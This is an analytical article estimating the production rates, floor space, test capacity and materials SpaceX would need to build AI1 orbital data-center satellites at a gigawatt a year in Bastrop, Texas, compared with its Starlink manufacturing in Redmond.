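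The surplus would be 8 or 9 gigawatts a year, and Starlink could not use much of it. SpaceX launched a little over 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025. Even if each of their successors carried 100 kilowatts of panels, two-thirds as much as AI1, the same number of satellites would use only 0.3 gigawatts. SpaceX could put the cells into ground panels for its data centers, but thin cells designed for orbit would be a poor choice on the ground. Tesla, which Musk also runs, is already planning for the ground market. Fox Business' *Tesla files plans for proposed $10.1B Texas solar manufacturing plant* describes a solar cell factory near Houston with more than 9,700 permanent jobs. SpaceX has given no comparable cost or job figures for its own cell factory.

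The surplus is most likely meant for growth. Ten gigawatts of cells a year is about what SpaceX would need for Musk's next target, 10 gigawatts of computing a year, which he hoped to reach by about the end of 2028. The permit filings are therefore evidence that SpaceX takes this target seriously enough to design a building for it, but they are much weaker evidence that it will meet the date.

### Water, roads, electricity and taxes

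Wastewater has caused the most trouble. In about 2023, SpaceX and The Boring Company, Musk's tunneling firm, which has a site nearby, proposed to discharge more than 100,000 gallons of treated wastewater a day into the Colorado River (the one in Texas, which runs through Austin and Bastrop), KVUE reported. Residents and Connie Schroeder, then Bastrop's mayor, objected. A consultant for the permit applicant told them that the plan was an interim solution, that monthly samples would demonstrate compliance, and that at least 97% of the flow would be "sanitary water," according to the Elgin Courier. "Sanitary water" here means ordinary sewage from toilets and sinks rather than industrial waste.

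In March 2024 the city, SpaceX and the utility Corix agreed to send SpaceX's wastewater to Bastrop's new $32.6 million treatment plant instead, with service to begin in early 2026. City manager Sylvia Carrillo said SpaceX would help pay for the plant and called the deal "exactly what the plant was built to accommodate" (Community Impact, *City of Bastrop wastewater treatment plant to serve SpaceX in 2026*, 2024).

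That agreement predates the solar factory, which will change what is in the wastewater. Cell factories use large amounts of very pure water to rinse wafers between chemical baths, some of which usually contain hydrofluoric acid. A city sewage plant removes little fluoride, so SpaceX would have to remove it on site first. The company's record gives residents some reason to watch this closely. Between May 2022 and early 2024, state regulators cited SpaceX and The Boring Company for at least 13 environmental violations, four of them major, according to Community Impact's *Fields to factories* (2024). Mel Hamner, a county commissioner, replied that the companies had been "a little slow sometimes to get the correct permits" but paid what they owed. Cooke reported in May 2026 that Musk had faced multiple fines over wastewater along the river.

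Hamner also said in 2024 that traffic from the two companies was not a problem on the nearby county roads. The companies had built one of them, Walker Watson Road, which the county then paved, and it could carry 1,700 cars a day, more than it needed to. According to Community Impact's *Bastrop to see infrastructure updates ahead of X relocation* (2024), a state transportation spokesperson said Musk's social media company X was seeking permits to design and build more turn lanes on FM 1209, a state road that serves the terminal plant. Both statements predate the solar factory, and by March 2026 The Real Deal again listed traffic among the local complaints.

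The factory's electricity use has received less attention, though that may change. At the solar industry's usual rates of consumption, growing the crystals and making the cells for 10 gigawatts a year would take about 100 megawatts of continuous power, comparable to a large data center on the ground. The first gigawatt or two would need only a fraction of that.

The tax dispute concerns fairly small sums. On May 26, 2026, Bastrop County commissioners nominated the $855 million terminal expansion for a state program that refunds sales tax, according to the Elgin Courier's *SpaceX closer to $855M Starlink expansion* (2026). SpaceX could receive $7,500 per employee, up to $3.75 million, which implies about 500 jobs. Some residents questioned the incentives and others praised the project's effect on the economy, according to the Elgin Courier's *SpaceX expansion wins county support amid community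 concerns* (2026). The commissioners answered that their vote only allowed SpaceX to apply to the state, and granted no local tax break or permit. The much larger tax abatement that made news in June was for Terafab, in Grimes County.

The refund would cover less than half of one percent of the investment, so it is unlikely to have determined SpaceX's decisions. The refund and the 2025 grant are both for terminals and chip packaging and don't depend on AI satellites, so SpaceX would not lose either by building the satellite factory late or elsewhere.

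## How many satellites does a gigawatt a year imply?

A gigawatt a year means 6,667 AI1 satellites a year if SpaceX counts each one at its peak of 150 kilowatts, or 8,333 if it counts each one at its average of 120. The calculation is a single division:

satellites per year = computing power added per year ÷ computing power per satellite

1,000,000 kW ÷ 150 kW ≈ 6,667

1,000,000 kW ÷ 120 kW ≈ 8,333

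Musk did not say whether the goal refers to peak power or power in ordinary use. Operators of data centers on the ground usually quote the most power a site can draw, which is an argument for using the peak. But computers rarely run at their peak. In the June video, transcribed in *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), Musk said it was "almost impossible" to get an Nvidia GB300 rack to its maximum. In ordinary use, 6,667 satellites would run at about 800 megawatts in total.

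Tom's Hardware's count of "more than 6,000" satellites a year is based on each satellite's peak power. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) uses average power to get 120 gigawatts for SpaceX's planned fleet of a million.

### A satellite every hour or so

Factory planners express a target like this as a takt time, from the German word for a musical beat. It is the average interval at which finished units must leave the factory:

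takt time = working time available ÷ units needed

| | Counted at peak (150 kW) | Counted at average (120 kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites per year | 6,667 | 8,333 |
| Satellites per day, working every day | 18 | 23 |
| Takt time, around the clock | 79 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Satellites per working day, 250 days a year | 27 | 33 |
| Takt time, two 8-hour shifts on those days | 36 minutes | 29 minutes |
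| Takt time, one 8-hour shift on those days | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |

If the factory closes at weekends and on holidays, it has to build almost half as many satellites again on each working day to meet the same annual target. A company in a hurry would probably run the slowest steps around the clock, especially long tests that need little attention, and do the rest in shifts.

A takt time of 79 minutes means that one satellite must leave the factory every 79 minutes, though each can spend weeks inside. SpaceX can also run several lines side by side. With four identical lines working around the clock, each would have to finish a satellite about every five hours. That is plenty of time to bolt a radiator to a frame, but not much time to find a leak in the radiator.

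### What SpaceX would have built by the end of 2027

To meet the rate over all of December 2027, SpaceX would have to finish 556 to 694 satellites that month. Musk didn't say how long the rate must last. If one week were enough, SpaceX would need to finish only 128 to 160 satellites that week, and it could announce that it had met the goal after building few others.

Suppose instead that output starts at zero on October 1 and rises in a straight line to the full rate on December 31. Over the quarter it averages half the full rate, so the total is half of a quarter of a year's output:

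½ × ¼ × 6,667 ≈ 830 satellites

½ × ¼ × 8,333 ≈ 1,040 satellites

Either number amounts to 125 megawatts of computing power, about as much as one large data center on the ground. On this path, SpaceX would build only 463 to 579 satellites in December, because it wouldn't reach a rate of a gigawatt a year until the end of the month.

Some press reports describe a much harder goal. The Real Deal wrote that SpaceX's goal was "to launch 6,500 satellites by the end of 2027." At peak power, 6,500 satellites come to 975 megawatts, so the number is almost certainly a year's output at the target rate, rounded down, which was mistaken for a total to be launched by that date.

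Even if SpaceX had a finished factory on January 1, 2027, and raised output steadily all year, it would have built only about 3,300 satellites by December 31, or 4,200 counted at average power. To launch 6,500 by then, it would have needed to launch more than 11 a day starting on the day of the video, when work on the assembly building had not begun. If SpaceX ends 2027 with several hundred satellites, readers of these reports may conclude that it missed its goal by more than 90%, even though it could have met the goal as Musk stated it.

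Outsiders will be able to check the launches. SpaceX's license, granted in November, requires it to report twice a year how many of the satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The reports won't include satellites that have been built but not launched. If the gigawatt is a production rate, the public will have to take SpaceX's word for it, at least at first.

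### A year's output in tons and square kilometers

At 70 kilowatts per ton, a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 14,300 tons if SpaceX uses the same measure of power, peak or average, for both the gigawatt and the 70 kilowatts. If it uses peak power for one and average power for the other, the total is either 11,400 tons (6,667 satellites at 1.7 tons each) or 17,900 tons (8,333 at 2.1 tons each). The heavier satellite is more likely, so the total is probably 14,300 or 17,900 tons, provided that SpaceX meets its weight target.

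At 14,300 tons a year, the satellites would weigh nearly six times as much as everything SpaceX now launches, which Musk put at about 2,500 tons a year, but this is a small output for a factory. An AI1 weighs about as much as a car, and a large car plant turns out 14,300 tons of cars in a week or two. Two or three trucks could carry the weight of a day's output, 39 tons, though the folded satellites may well take up too much room for that. Moving material through the buildings shouldn't be a serious problem at this rate.

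The solar panel area is more demanding. A year's arrays would cover 4 square kilometers for 6,667 satellites, or 5 square kilometers for 8,333. SpaceX would have to finish one and a half to two soccer fields of folding solar panel every day, with a working electrical connection to every cell.

The radiators would cover 0.73 to 0.92 square kilometers, counting one face of each panel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, the International Space Station's cooling system has 422 square meters of radiator and sheds about 70 kilowatts. Gigasat would have to make five or six times that area every day. The station's radiators need far more area for the same heat because they run much cooler than AI1's would. Even so, the comparison suggests how little experience anyone has making large space radiators in quantity. Ian Dahl said in the video that AI1's radiator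 is about the same size as the solar array of a Starlink V3 satellite. SpaceX therefore has a design for folding and unfolding a panel that big, but not one that carries hot liquid.

### How many satellites would be in the building at once

The rate also determines how crowded the factory is. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the number of things in a system to how fast they arrive and how long they stay:

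satellites in progress = satellites finished per day × days each one spends in the factory

It holds for long-run averages in any steady process, whatever the order of the work. SpaceX has not said how long an AI1 would take to assemble and test, so the table gives several possibilities.

| Days from first assembly to final test | In progress, counted at peak | In progress, counted at average |
|---|---|---|
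| 5 | 91 | 114 |
| 15 | 274 | 342 |
| 30 | 548 | 685 |
| 60 | 1,096 | 1,370 |

A traditional communications satellite often takes more than a year to build. At that pace, Gigasat would have to hold a whole year's output at once. If each satellite instead spent 30 days in the factory, and a folded AI1 and the space around it took up 1,500 square feet, which is only a guess, Gigasat would need 0.8 to 1 million square feet of assembly and test floor. That is not much less than the existing terminal plant. Halving the time would halve the space needed, so SpaceX could gain more from shortening a test than from expanding the building.

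The same law applies to each piece of test equipment. Engineers normally test a spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, where they heat and cool it repeatedly to imitate conditions in orbit. If every AI1 spent three days in a chamber, SpaceX would need chamber space for 55 to 68 satellites. Testing only one satellite in ten would reduce that to six or seven, but sampling is reasonable only once the design has stopped changing and the early satellites have worked in orbit.

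The end of 2027 is also harder than the monthly total suggests, because each satellite spends 30 days in the factory. SpaceX would have to start in November the satellites it finishes in December. Under the straight-line path, it would need parts for about 830 finished satellites and, by Little's law, another 548 still in production at New Year, or almost 1,400 sets. Counting at average power, it would need more than 1,700. Suppliers would have to deliver most of these parts before the factory had shown that it could reach the target rate.

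The computers are by far the most valuable of those parts, and SpaceX can limit how many are in unfinished satellites by installing them late. Workers could test the rest of the satellite with a heater in place of the computer, then install the computer, say, five days before completion. About 100 computers would then be in unfinished satellites at any time, instead of more than 500.

### What test failures add

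Not every satellite that workers start will be fit to launch. If SpaceX scraps some of them, it has to start more:

satellites to start = good satellites needed ÷ share that ends up good

If the factory scraps 5% of the satellites it starts, it must start 7,018 a year to finish 6,667, or 8,772 to finish 8,333. At a 10% scrap rate, it must start 7,407 or 9,259.

If a satellite failed a test because of a bad pump, most factories would replace the pump and test again rather than scrap the satellite, so failures mostly cause delays. Suppose each satellite goes through ten tests and passes each one 98% of the time. The chance of passing all ten at the first attempt is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one satellite in five would need a repair. At the target rate, SpaceX would be sending three or four satellites a day for repair. If a repair takes ten days on average, the building would hold 30 to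 40 more satellites.

That is manageable, but early production is usually much worse. With a 90% pass rate on each test, only 35% of satellites would pass all ten without a repair, and the factory would have to repair 12 to 15 a day while still increasing production.

SpaceX has published no failure rates for its satellite factories. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' radio links, the company said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. This is an impressive record of getting rid of old and failing satellites, but it doesn't show how many stopped working early and burned up, or how many failed on the ground. If the gigawatt means working computers in orbit, SpaceX must start building extra satellites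 to replace those that fail soon after launch, just as it must to replace those scrapped in the factory.

### Ten gigawatts, a hundred gigawatts and larger satellites

Musk hoped to increase the rate tenfold in each of the two years after 2027. If the satellites were the size of AI1, the number needed would grow in proportion. Fewer would be needed with the larger version Musk described in July, which has about 250 kilowatts at peak and 160 on average. In each range below, the first number uses peak power and the second average power.

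| Computing power added per year | AI1 satellites per year | Takt time for AI1, around the clock | Larger satellites per year | Total mass at 70 kW per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 6,667 to 8,333 | 79 to 63 minutes | 4,000 to 6,250 | 14,300 tons |
| 10 GW | 66,667 to 83,333 | 7.9 to 6.3 minutes | 40,000 to 62,500 | 143,000 tons |
| 100 GW | 666,667 to 833,333 | 47 to 38 seconds | 400,000 to 625,000 | 1.43 million tons |

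At 100 gigawatts a year, the factory would turn out AI1s faster than a car assembly line usually turns out cars, which is about one a minute. Each satellite would have to unfold to 70 meters and then work for years without repair. The solar arrays made in a year would cover at least 400 square kilometers, about half the area of New York City.

At 70 kilowatts per ton, 100 gigawatts of AI1s would weigh 1.43 million tons, more than the million tons a year that Musk thought Starship could be carrying to orbit in "about 3 years". To fit within a million tons, SpaceX would have to raise the power per ton to 100 kilowatts.

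Counted at peak power, a larger satellite reduces the number needed each year by 40%, from 6,667 to 4,000, and lengthens the takt time from 79 minutes to 131. SpaceX would need fewer final assemblies, thrusters and laser terminals, and would have fewer satellites to test. But the total solar panel area stays at about 4 square kilometers, because generating a gigawatt takes the same amount of sunlight regardless of the number of satellites. The cell factory would have to produce just as much, and the panels would be harder to handle.

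Counted at average power, the larger version reduces the number of satellites by only 25%, from 8,333 to 6,250, because Musk raised the peak much more than the average. The definition of a gigawatt also matters more with the larger version, since counting at average power requires 56% more satellites than counting at peak, compared with 25% more for the June design. A company that wanted to report a gigawatt early would therefore have a stronger reason to count at peak.

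The FCC approved up to a million SpaceX satellites on November 25, 2026, as Marcia Smith reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). At 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would reach that limit in 14 to 18 months with satellites of AI1's size. The higher targets therefore require either much more powerful satellites or a license for many more of them.

SpaceX's 2027 goal of a gigawatt a year is far too low for the fleet it has asked to build. The FCC requires SpaceX to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. A factory that made a gigawatt a year from January 2028 onward would have built 53,000 to 66,000 satellites by the 2035 deadline, well short of the 100,000 required. To go from 10% to half in three years, SpaceX would have to deploy an average of 133,000 a year, and then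 250,000 a year to finish. Those rates equal 20 and 37.5 gigawatts a year at AI1's peak power.

The million satellites would probably not all be AI1s. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its license application, says the company plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits. In March, SpaceX gave the FCC an example layout of 998,240 satellites, with about half in sun-synchronous orbits and the other half in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. A satellite in one of the tilted orbits spends roughly a third of its time in Earth's shadow. An AI1 that shut down in shadow would average about 80 kilowatts there, so a gigawatt would take 12,500 of them. One that kept computing would need a large battery and about 50% more solar panel area to charge it. The 6,667 figure applies only to satellites that are nearly always in sunlight.

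### Replacing the satellites that wear out

A factory's output adds to the fleet only until the first satellites retire. After that, some of it goes to replacing them:

replacements per year = satellites in the fleet ÷ service life in years

SpaceX's technical filing gives no service life. Ars Technica's *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) uses five years, the rough lifetime of a data center GPU. With that lifetime, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 satellites a year, or 548 a day, to maintain a fleet of a million. The replacements would total 30 gigawatts a year at peak power, or 24 at average power. Building them would take 24 to 30 factories running at the 2027 goal.

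Scientific American's *It's time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations* estimates that maintaining a million satellites would take about ten Starship launches a day, which agrees with this calculation if each rocket carries about 55 satellites. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* implies that SpaceX now disposes of between one and two satellites a day.

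Satellites may stay in service longer than five years. On the ground, operators often retire working GPUs because newer ones can do more with the same electricity. In orbit, an old satellite's electricity costs nothing and SpaceX can't redirect it to a newer chip, so the company has less reason to retire a satellite that still works. A ten-year life would halve the replacements to 100,000 a year. But once the fleet reached its licensed limit, every old satellite would occupy a place that a better one could fill, which would give SpaceX a reason to retire it early.

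Replacement also limits how large the fleet can grow at one gigawatt a year. By Little's law, a fleet that gains a steady gigawatt of satellites a year, each lasting five years, would stop growing at 5 gigawatts, or 33,000 to 42,000 satellites. If production began in late 2027, the first satellites would be due for retirement in late 2032, and within about a year the factory's entire output would go to replacements.

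## How does that compare with Starlink manufacturing?

The Gigasat goal is about twice as many satellites as SpaceX already makes. Its Starlink factory in Redmond, Washington, makes about 70 internet satellites a week, or 3,640 a year, while producing a gigawatt of capacity a year would take 6,667 to 8,333 AI1s. But most of the Starlinks made in Redmond are much smaller than AI1s, so the goal is about seven or eight times Redmond's output by weight and more than ten times by solar panel area.

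### How Redmond makes satellites

SpaceX has more than 700,000 square feet of floor space in Washington state, according to Starlink's annual review, *Progress 2025*. That includes a 270,000-square-foot campus in Woodinville, near Redmond, which it added in 2025 to make room for higher output. SpaceX also uses some of its Redmond space to make antennas for Starlink's ground stations.

SpaceX has published little about the order of work on the Starlink line, but the satellite's shape explains part of the line's speed. Each Starlink has a flat body that holds antennas, electronics, lasers, thrusters and folded solar panels. A flat body should be quick to assemble, since workers can reach most of it without climbing inside. It also lets SpaceX stack the satellites directly on top of one another in the rocket, without a separate mount for each.

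SpaceX makes many Starlink parts itself, including machined parts and assembled circuit boards, and says that this has raised yields and cut the cost of each satellite. It also keeps changing the design. In January 2025, it began launching a lighter version of its current model, the V2 Mini, that fixed known weaknesses in earlier satellites.

SpaceX's Redmond factory makes 70 Starlink satellites a week, or one every 144 minutes on average. Gigasat would have to finish one every 63 to 79 minutes. No other satellite maker comes close to either pace. Amazon, Redmond's neighbor and nearest American rival, said in May that it could make "tens of satellites a week", according to GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond*.

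### Output since 2019

SpaceX has only occasionally stated its production rate, so launches are a better record of the early years. The counts below are rounded from public launch logs.

| Year | Starlink satellites launched | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120 | 2 |
| 2020 | About 830 | 16 |
| 2021 | About 990 | 19 |
| 2022 | About 1,700 | 33 |
| 2023 | About 2,000 | 38 |
| 2024 | About 2,000 | 38 |
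| 2025 | More than 3,000 | At least 58 |

SpaceX's announced rates tend to be higher than those in this table. In 2020 it told the FCC that it was making 120 satellites a month, about 28 a week, but it didn't launch that many a week until 2022. Part of the gap arose because SpaceX launched no Starlinks in July and August 2021, while it was switching to a version with lasers.

Starlink said its factory had "achieved and exceeded" 70 satellites a week in 2025. Launches averaged closer to 60 a week that year, so 70 was a peak rate.

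By 2026, about 70 satellites a week had become the normal rate. SpaceX's IPO filing gives that average for December 2025 to April 2026, GeekWire reported, and the growth of the fleet supports it. SpaceX had about 9,600 satellites in orbit at the end of March. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* puts the total at 11,100 at the end of September, after a gain of 900 in the third quarter. The fleet therefore grew by 1,500 in 26 weeks. SpaceX also retires about 260 satellites every six months, so it must have launched about 1,760, or 68 a week. Because the fleet totals are rounded to the nearest hundred, this estimate could be off by about four a week either way, but it is close enough to treat 70 as a sustained rate.

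Satellite counts can greatly understate growth. SpaceX launched about as many Starlinks in 2024 as in 2023, but its prospectus shows that Starlink launches rose from 63 to 89, and that the total mass it put into orbit for all purposes rose from 1,210 to 1,699 tons. Each Starlink rocket carried fewer satellites on average because the satellites had become bigger. Many of the 2023 rockets carried around 50 of the older, smaller model, while nearly all of those in 2024 carried about 20 V2 Minis.

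From 2020 to 2026, Redmond's output grew a little more than fourfold by number of satellites and roughly ninefold by weight. Throughout that period, SpaceX already had paying customers for the product and a rocket, Falcon 9, that flew regularly.

### The V3, which comes first

Starlink's next satellite, the V3, is much closer to AI1 in size. hi-tech.ua's *SpaceX Starlink V3 satellites will provide gigabit internet* gives its weight as up to 2 tons, compared with about 600 kilograms for a V2 Mini and 300 for the first generation. *Starlink V3 Satellites*, on the anonymous website Internet in Space, gives 1,760 kilograms and a length of about 7 meters, too long to fit across the nose of a Falcon 9. Neither source is strong, but they roughly agree on the weight, and SpaceX has long said the V3 needs Starship.

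An AI1 would weigh about 2.1 tons, only slightly more than a V3, so V3 production is the best available test of whether SpaceX can make large satellites in quantity, though it has barely begun.

In October 2025, SpaceX expected to launch the first V3 satellites early in 2026. Starship carried 20 of them on its thirteenth test flight, on July 24, 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). The flight was suborbital, so the satellites could work only briefly before falling back to Earth. SpaceX used that time to connect all 20 through every laser link.

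Starship released the first 26 V3s to stay in orbit on September 28, according to Wall's *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship* noted that they would add capacity only after passing their checks in orbit and entering service. Starship released another 26 on November 13, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Despliega Starship 26 satélites Starlink V3 en exitosa órbita terrestre* (2026). TecStudio's *SpaceX confirma que 26 novos satélites Starlink V3 estão saudáveis* (2026) reported that SpaceX said the next day that all 26 were healthy and had begun climbing to their working orbit. By mid-November, SpaceX had flown 72 V3s and had 52 in orbit, about the number of V2 Minis that Redmond makes in five days.

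The company's forecast is far higher. After SpaceX's August earnings call, CTech's *SpaceX lays out its $100 billion vision after first public earnings* reported that the company expected to launch at least 1,000 V3s over the next year. Musk was less definite. In the transcript published by SpaceX (2026), a shareholder asks how soon the V3s will improve the service, and Musk answers that this would take a critical mass, "probably at least on the order of about 1,000", which SpaceX would reach in approximately the second quarter of 2027. His "at least" describes how many satellites it would take for customers to notice a difference, and he didn't guarantee that number. ISPreview called the date "a little bit optimistic" because Starship had yet to fly commercially.

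Expecting 1,000 V3s in orbit by the end of June 2027 looks more optimistic now. SpaceX would have to launch 948 in the 33 weeks after the November flight, or about 29 a week. The two batches so far were 46 days apart, which is about four satellites a week. At 26 per flight, reaching 1,000 would take 37 more flights, more than one a week. If each Starship carried 60, as hi-tech.ua says it eventually could, 16 flights would be enough. SpaceX caught the returning ship after the November mission, the first catch following an orbital flight (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). That should help it fly more often.

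None of this proves that the factory is slow, since the V3s had to wait for Starship and SpaceX may have many more of them in storage. But 29 V3s a week would weigh 51 to 58 tons, while the 70 V2 Minis Redmond builds each week weigh about 42. Unless SpaceX cuts back on V2 Minis, it must more than double the tonnage of satellites it builds each week, not counting Gigasat's output.

Musk expects to launch about ten times as many V3s as V2s, and Gulf News' *SpaceX eyes massive Starlink expansion to 100,000+ V3 satellites amid blockbuster IPO* gives a possible production rate of 5,000 to 10,000 V3s a year. Each year's satellites would weigh 8,800 to 20,000 tons in total, about as much as the Gigasat goal. SpaceX therefore hopes to increase production of two types of large satellite at nearly the same time, and both will need many of the same engineers and parts.

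### The goal measured against current output

SpaceX has not published the solar array area of the V3 as built. The dimensions it gave the FCC in 2022 imply about 105 square meters of panel on a V2 Mini and about 257 on the larger satellite then planned for Starship, but the design has since changed. In the June video, Ian Dahl compared the V3's array with AI1's radiator, which has 110 square meters on each face. If he meant one face of the radiator and the whole array, the V3 has less than half the area planned in 2022. The table therefore gives a range of about 110 to 257 square meters for the V3.

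It also assumes that every array produces 250 watts per square meter in sunlight, SpaceX's design figure for AI1. The ranges for Gigasat depend on whether SpaceX measures the gigawatt as peak or average power.

| Per year | Starlink now (70 V2 Minis a week) | 1,000 V3s | Gigasat goal | Goal compared with Starlink now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 3,640 | 1,000 | 6,667 to 8,333 | 1.8 to 2.3 times |
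| Mass | 2,200 tons | 1,800 to 2,000 tons | 14,300 to 17,900 tons | 6.5 to 8 times |
| Solar array area | 0.38 km² | 0.11 to 0.26 km² | 4 to 5 km² | 10 to 13 times |
| Electrical power in sunlight | 96 MW | 28 to 64 MW | 1,000 to 1,250 MW | 10 to 13 times |
| Electrical power averaged over each orbit | 64 MW | 18 to 43 MW | About 1,000 to 1,250 MW | 16 to 20 times |

The ratios differ because each one multiplies two things:

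goal ÷ current output = ratio of satellite numbers × ratio of one satellite to another

Counting at peak power, SpaceX needs to make 1.83 times as many satellites as it does now. Each AI1 weighs about 3.6 times as much as a V2 Mini, so the mass ratio is 1.83 × 3.6, or about 6.5. Each also has 5.7 times the panel area, which gives a panel-area ratio of 10.5. The ratio in the last row is higher still because a Starlink typically spends about a third of each orbit in shadow, while an AI1 would spend almost none.

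The mass ratio may be too low. At 600 kilograms each, 26 weeks of Redmond's output would weigh 1,092 tons, but SpaceX put 1,041 tons into orbit in the first half of 2026, including customers' cargo. Either some satellites were waiting on the ground or a V2 Mini weighs less than 600 kilograms. If it weighs 500 kilograms, the goal is 8 to 10 times current output by mass.

The relevant ratio depends on the job. Loading software, checking the lasers and moving the finished product to a truck take the same work for satellites of any size, so Gigasat needs about twice Redmond's capacity for those jobs. Joining solar cells and most of the work on the wings grow with area. Weight is probably the best single guide for the factory as a whole, since a heavier satellite usually has more material to cut, join and test.

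The estimate of floor space depends heavily on whether it is scaled by number of satellites or by weight. Redmond and Woodinville have about 190 square feet for each satellite they make in a year. At that ratio, making 6,667 AI1s a year would take 1.3 million square feet. If space grew with weight instead, it would take 4.6 million, far more than SpaceX has built or is known to be building at Bastrop, even counting the terminal plant and the solar cell factory. The second figure is probably too high, because machines can make large areas of identical panel in a fairly small space. But doubling Redmond's floor space would still underestimate the size of the factory.

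### Is the AI satellite the easier one?

Musk argues that AI1 is simpler than a Starlink satellite because it lacks Starlink's "super complex antennas". The Miami Herald quotes him as saying, "Given the two, the easier one to design for is the AI satellite." His conclusion is about design, not whether AI1 would be easier to make, or easier to make at a rate of 7,000 a year.

There is a good case that a data center satellite has a simpler design than a Starlink. A Starlink's main antennas are phased arrays, flat panels of many small antenna elements. The satellite steers a beam by adjusting the timing of the signal at each element, without moving any parts. It must aim many beams at once while crossing the sky at more than 7 kilometers a second, and it must avoid interfering with other users of the same frequencies. A V3 Starlink is supposed to send about a terabit per second to the ground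 this way. Leaving out these antennas removes a lot of specialized chips, calibration and software.

The requirements for an AI satellite are also easier to meet in some ways. A Starlink goes in and out of sunlight about 15 times a day, and the repeated heating and cooling strains joints and wears out batteries. An AI1 would avoid most of these cycles. It would also lose less than 2% of its computing power if one of its 72 GPU packages failed, provided the software could work around the failure. And Nvidia has already done most of the design work for the computer, which is the most complicated part.

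The argument is much weaker for manufacturing. Every Starlink terminal also contains a phased array, and by the end of 2025 SpaceX was making more than 170,000 terminal kits a week across the United States. The antennas are hard to design, but SpaceX has already designed them and learned to make them cheaply.

A radiator's physics is simpler than an antenna's, but nobody has mass-produced large folding radiators for space. SpaceX knows how to make the antennas but not the radiator that replaces them, so AI1 could be harder to mass-produce than a Starlink satellite even if Musk is right about the design.

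The design may also be getting more complex. In October, SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) described an AI satellite that could move 10 terabits of data per second, about ten times what a V3 sends to the ground. Answering people's questions requires far less, so that capacity would make more sense if the satellites worked together on large jobs or carried internet traffic as well. If all the data went by laser, each satellite would need the equivalent of 25 of SpaceX's planned upgraded links, at 400 gigabits per second each. If some of it went by radio, the satellites would again need complex antennas.

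### What carries over

Much of AI1 is familiar work for SpaceX, though the quantities are often new:

| Part | What SpaceX makes or does now | What a gigawatt a year of AI1s would need |
|---|---|---|
| Laser links | About 11,000 a year, three for each V2 Mini | 20,000 to 25,000 a year, if each AI1 carries three |
| Thrusters | Electric thrusters for 3,640 satellites a year | Enough to move six to eight times the mass |
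| Solar wings | 0.38 km² a year | 4 to 5 km² a year |
| Large folding radiators | None on Starlink, as far as SpaceX has disclosed | 0.73 to 0.92 km² a year |
| Pumped liquid cooling in space | A few spacecraft | 6,667 to 8,333 systems a year |
| GPU racks | Thousands on the ground | One in every satellite, with no repairs |

The lasers carry over best from Starlink. More than 24,000 of them connect the Starlink fleet, and SpaceX has begun selling a small version for other companies' satellites. The July test suggests that the V3's laser links also work. Gigasat would need roughly 24,000 lasers a year, about double the present production rate. If AI1 uses the same unit, increasing production would mostly mean buying more machines and training more people.

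Flight software should carry over well too. SpaceX flies more than 11,000 satellites that automatically maneuver to avoid other objects, and a newcomer would find it hard to match that experience. The software will still need changes for AI1's much wider, more flexible frame.

SpaceX's electric thrusters use power from the solar panels to expel gas at very high speed, which saves propellant but produces little thrust. A satellite 3.6 times as heavy needs more thrusters, or larger ones, to climb at the same rate. An AI1's solar panels supply 150 kilowatts, which is plenty for this as long as the computer is turned down for most of the climb.

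AI1's power system is only partly familiar to SpaceX. On the table's assumptions, a V2 Mini's panels would produce about 26 kilowatts, less than a fifth of AI1's 150. SpaceX already has teams that design switches, cables and converters, but AI1's have to handle several times as much power. Bastrop's circuit board plant quadrupled its output of bare boards during 2025, according to Starlink, and the site also does its own die-casting and plastic molding.

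The terminal business helps more generally, because Bastrop's staff know how to build a factory quickly, buy parts by the million and keep automated lines running. But terminals are consumer products, and if one in a hundred fails, SpaceX mails out replacements. The people who know how to build satellites work about 1,800 miles away in Washington state, and they still have to get the V3 satellite into production. SpaceX can move some of them or hire others, but experienced people may be harder to find than machines.

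### What is new at this scale

The 70-meter wingspan is probably one of AI1's less worrying features. The V3 reportedly measures about 60 meters from tip to tip, so SpaceX has already folded, launched and opened something nearly as long. But AI1's wings have to be two to five times as deep, depending on the V3's true area, so they need more folds, hinges and wiring and are harder to keep stiff. SpaceX should be able to use the V3s now in orbit to check how well its models predict the way such wings bend and sway.

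Liquid cooling is a bigger step. A Starlink gets rid of far less heat than an orbital data center satellite would, so SpaceX has never had to build liquid cooling systems on an assembly line. Its Dragon capsules, which carry cargo and astronauts to the space station, do pump coolant through external radiators. But SpaceX has built only a few Dragons, it inspects and refurbishes them between flights, and their radiators are fixed in place. At Gigasat, workers would have to fill, seal and test 18 to 23 cooling systems a day, each with a radiator that unfolds.

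GPUs are new to SpaceX's satellite production, but its staff have plenty of experience installing racks and finding faulty ones, because the company runs some of the largest AI computing sites in the world, with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in mid-2026. Nobody can repair a rack in orbit, so SpaceX would want to find weak parts before launch by running each computer hard, which engineers call burn-in. If burn-in took three days, Gigasat would have 55 to 68 racks running at any time and would need about 7 to 8 megawatts of power and cooling at average load. That is easy to supply on a site that has planned for a solar cell factory.

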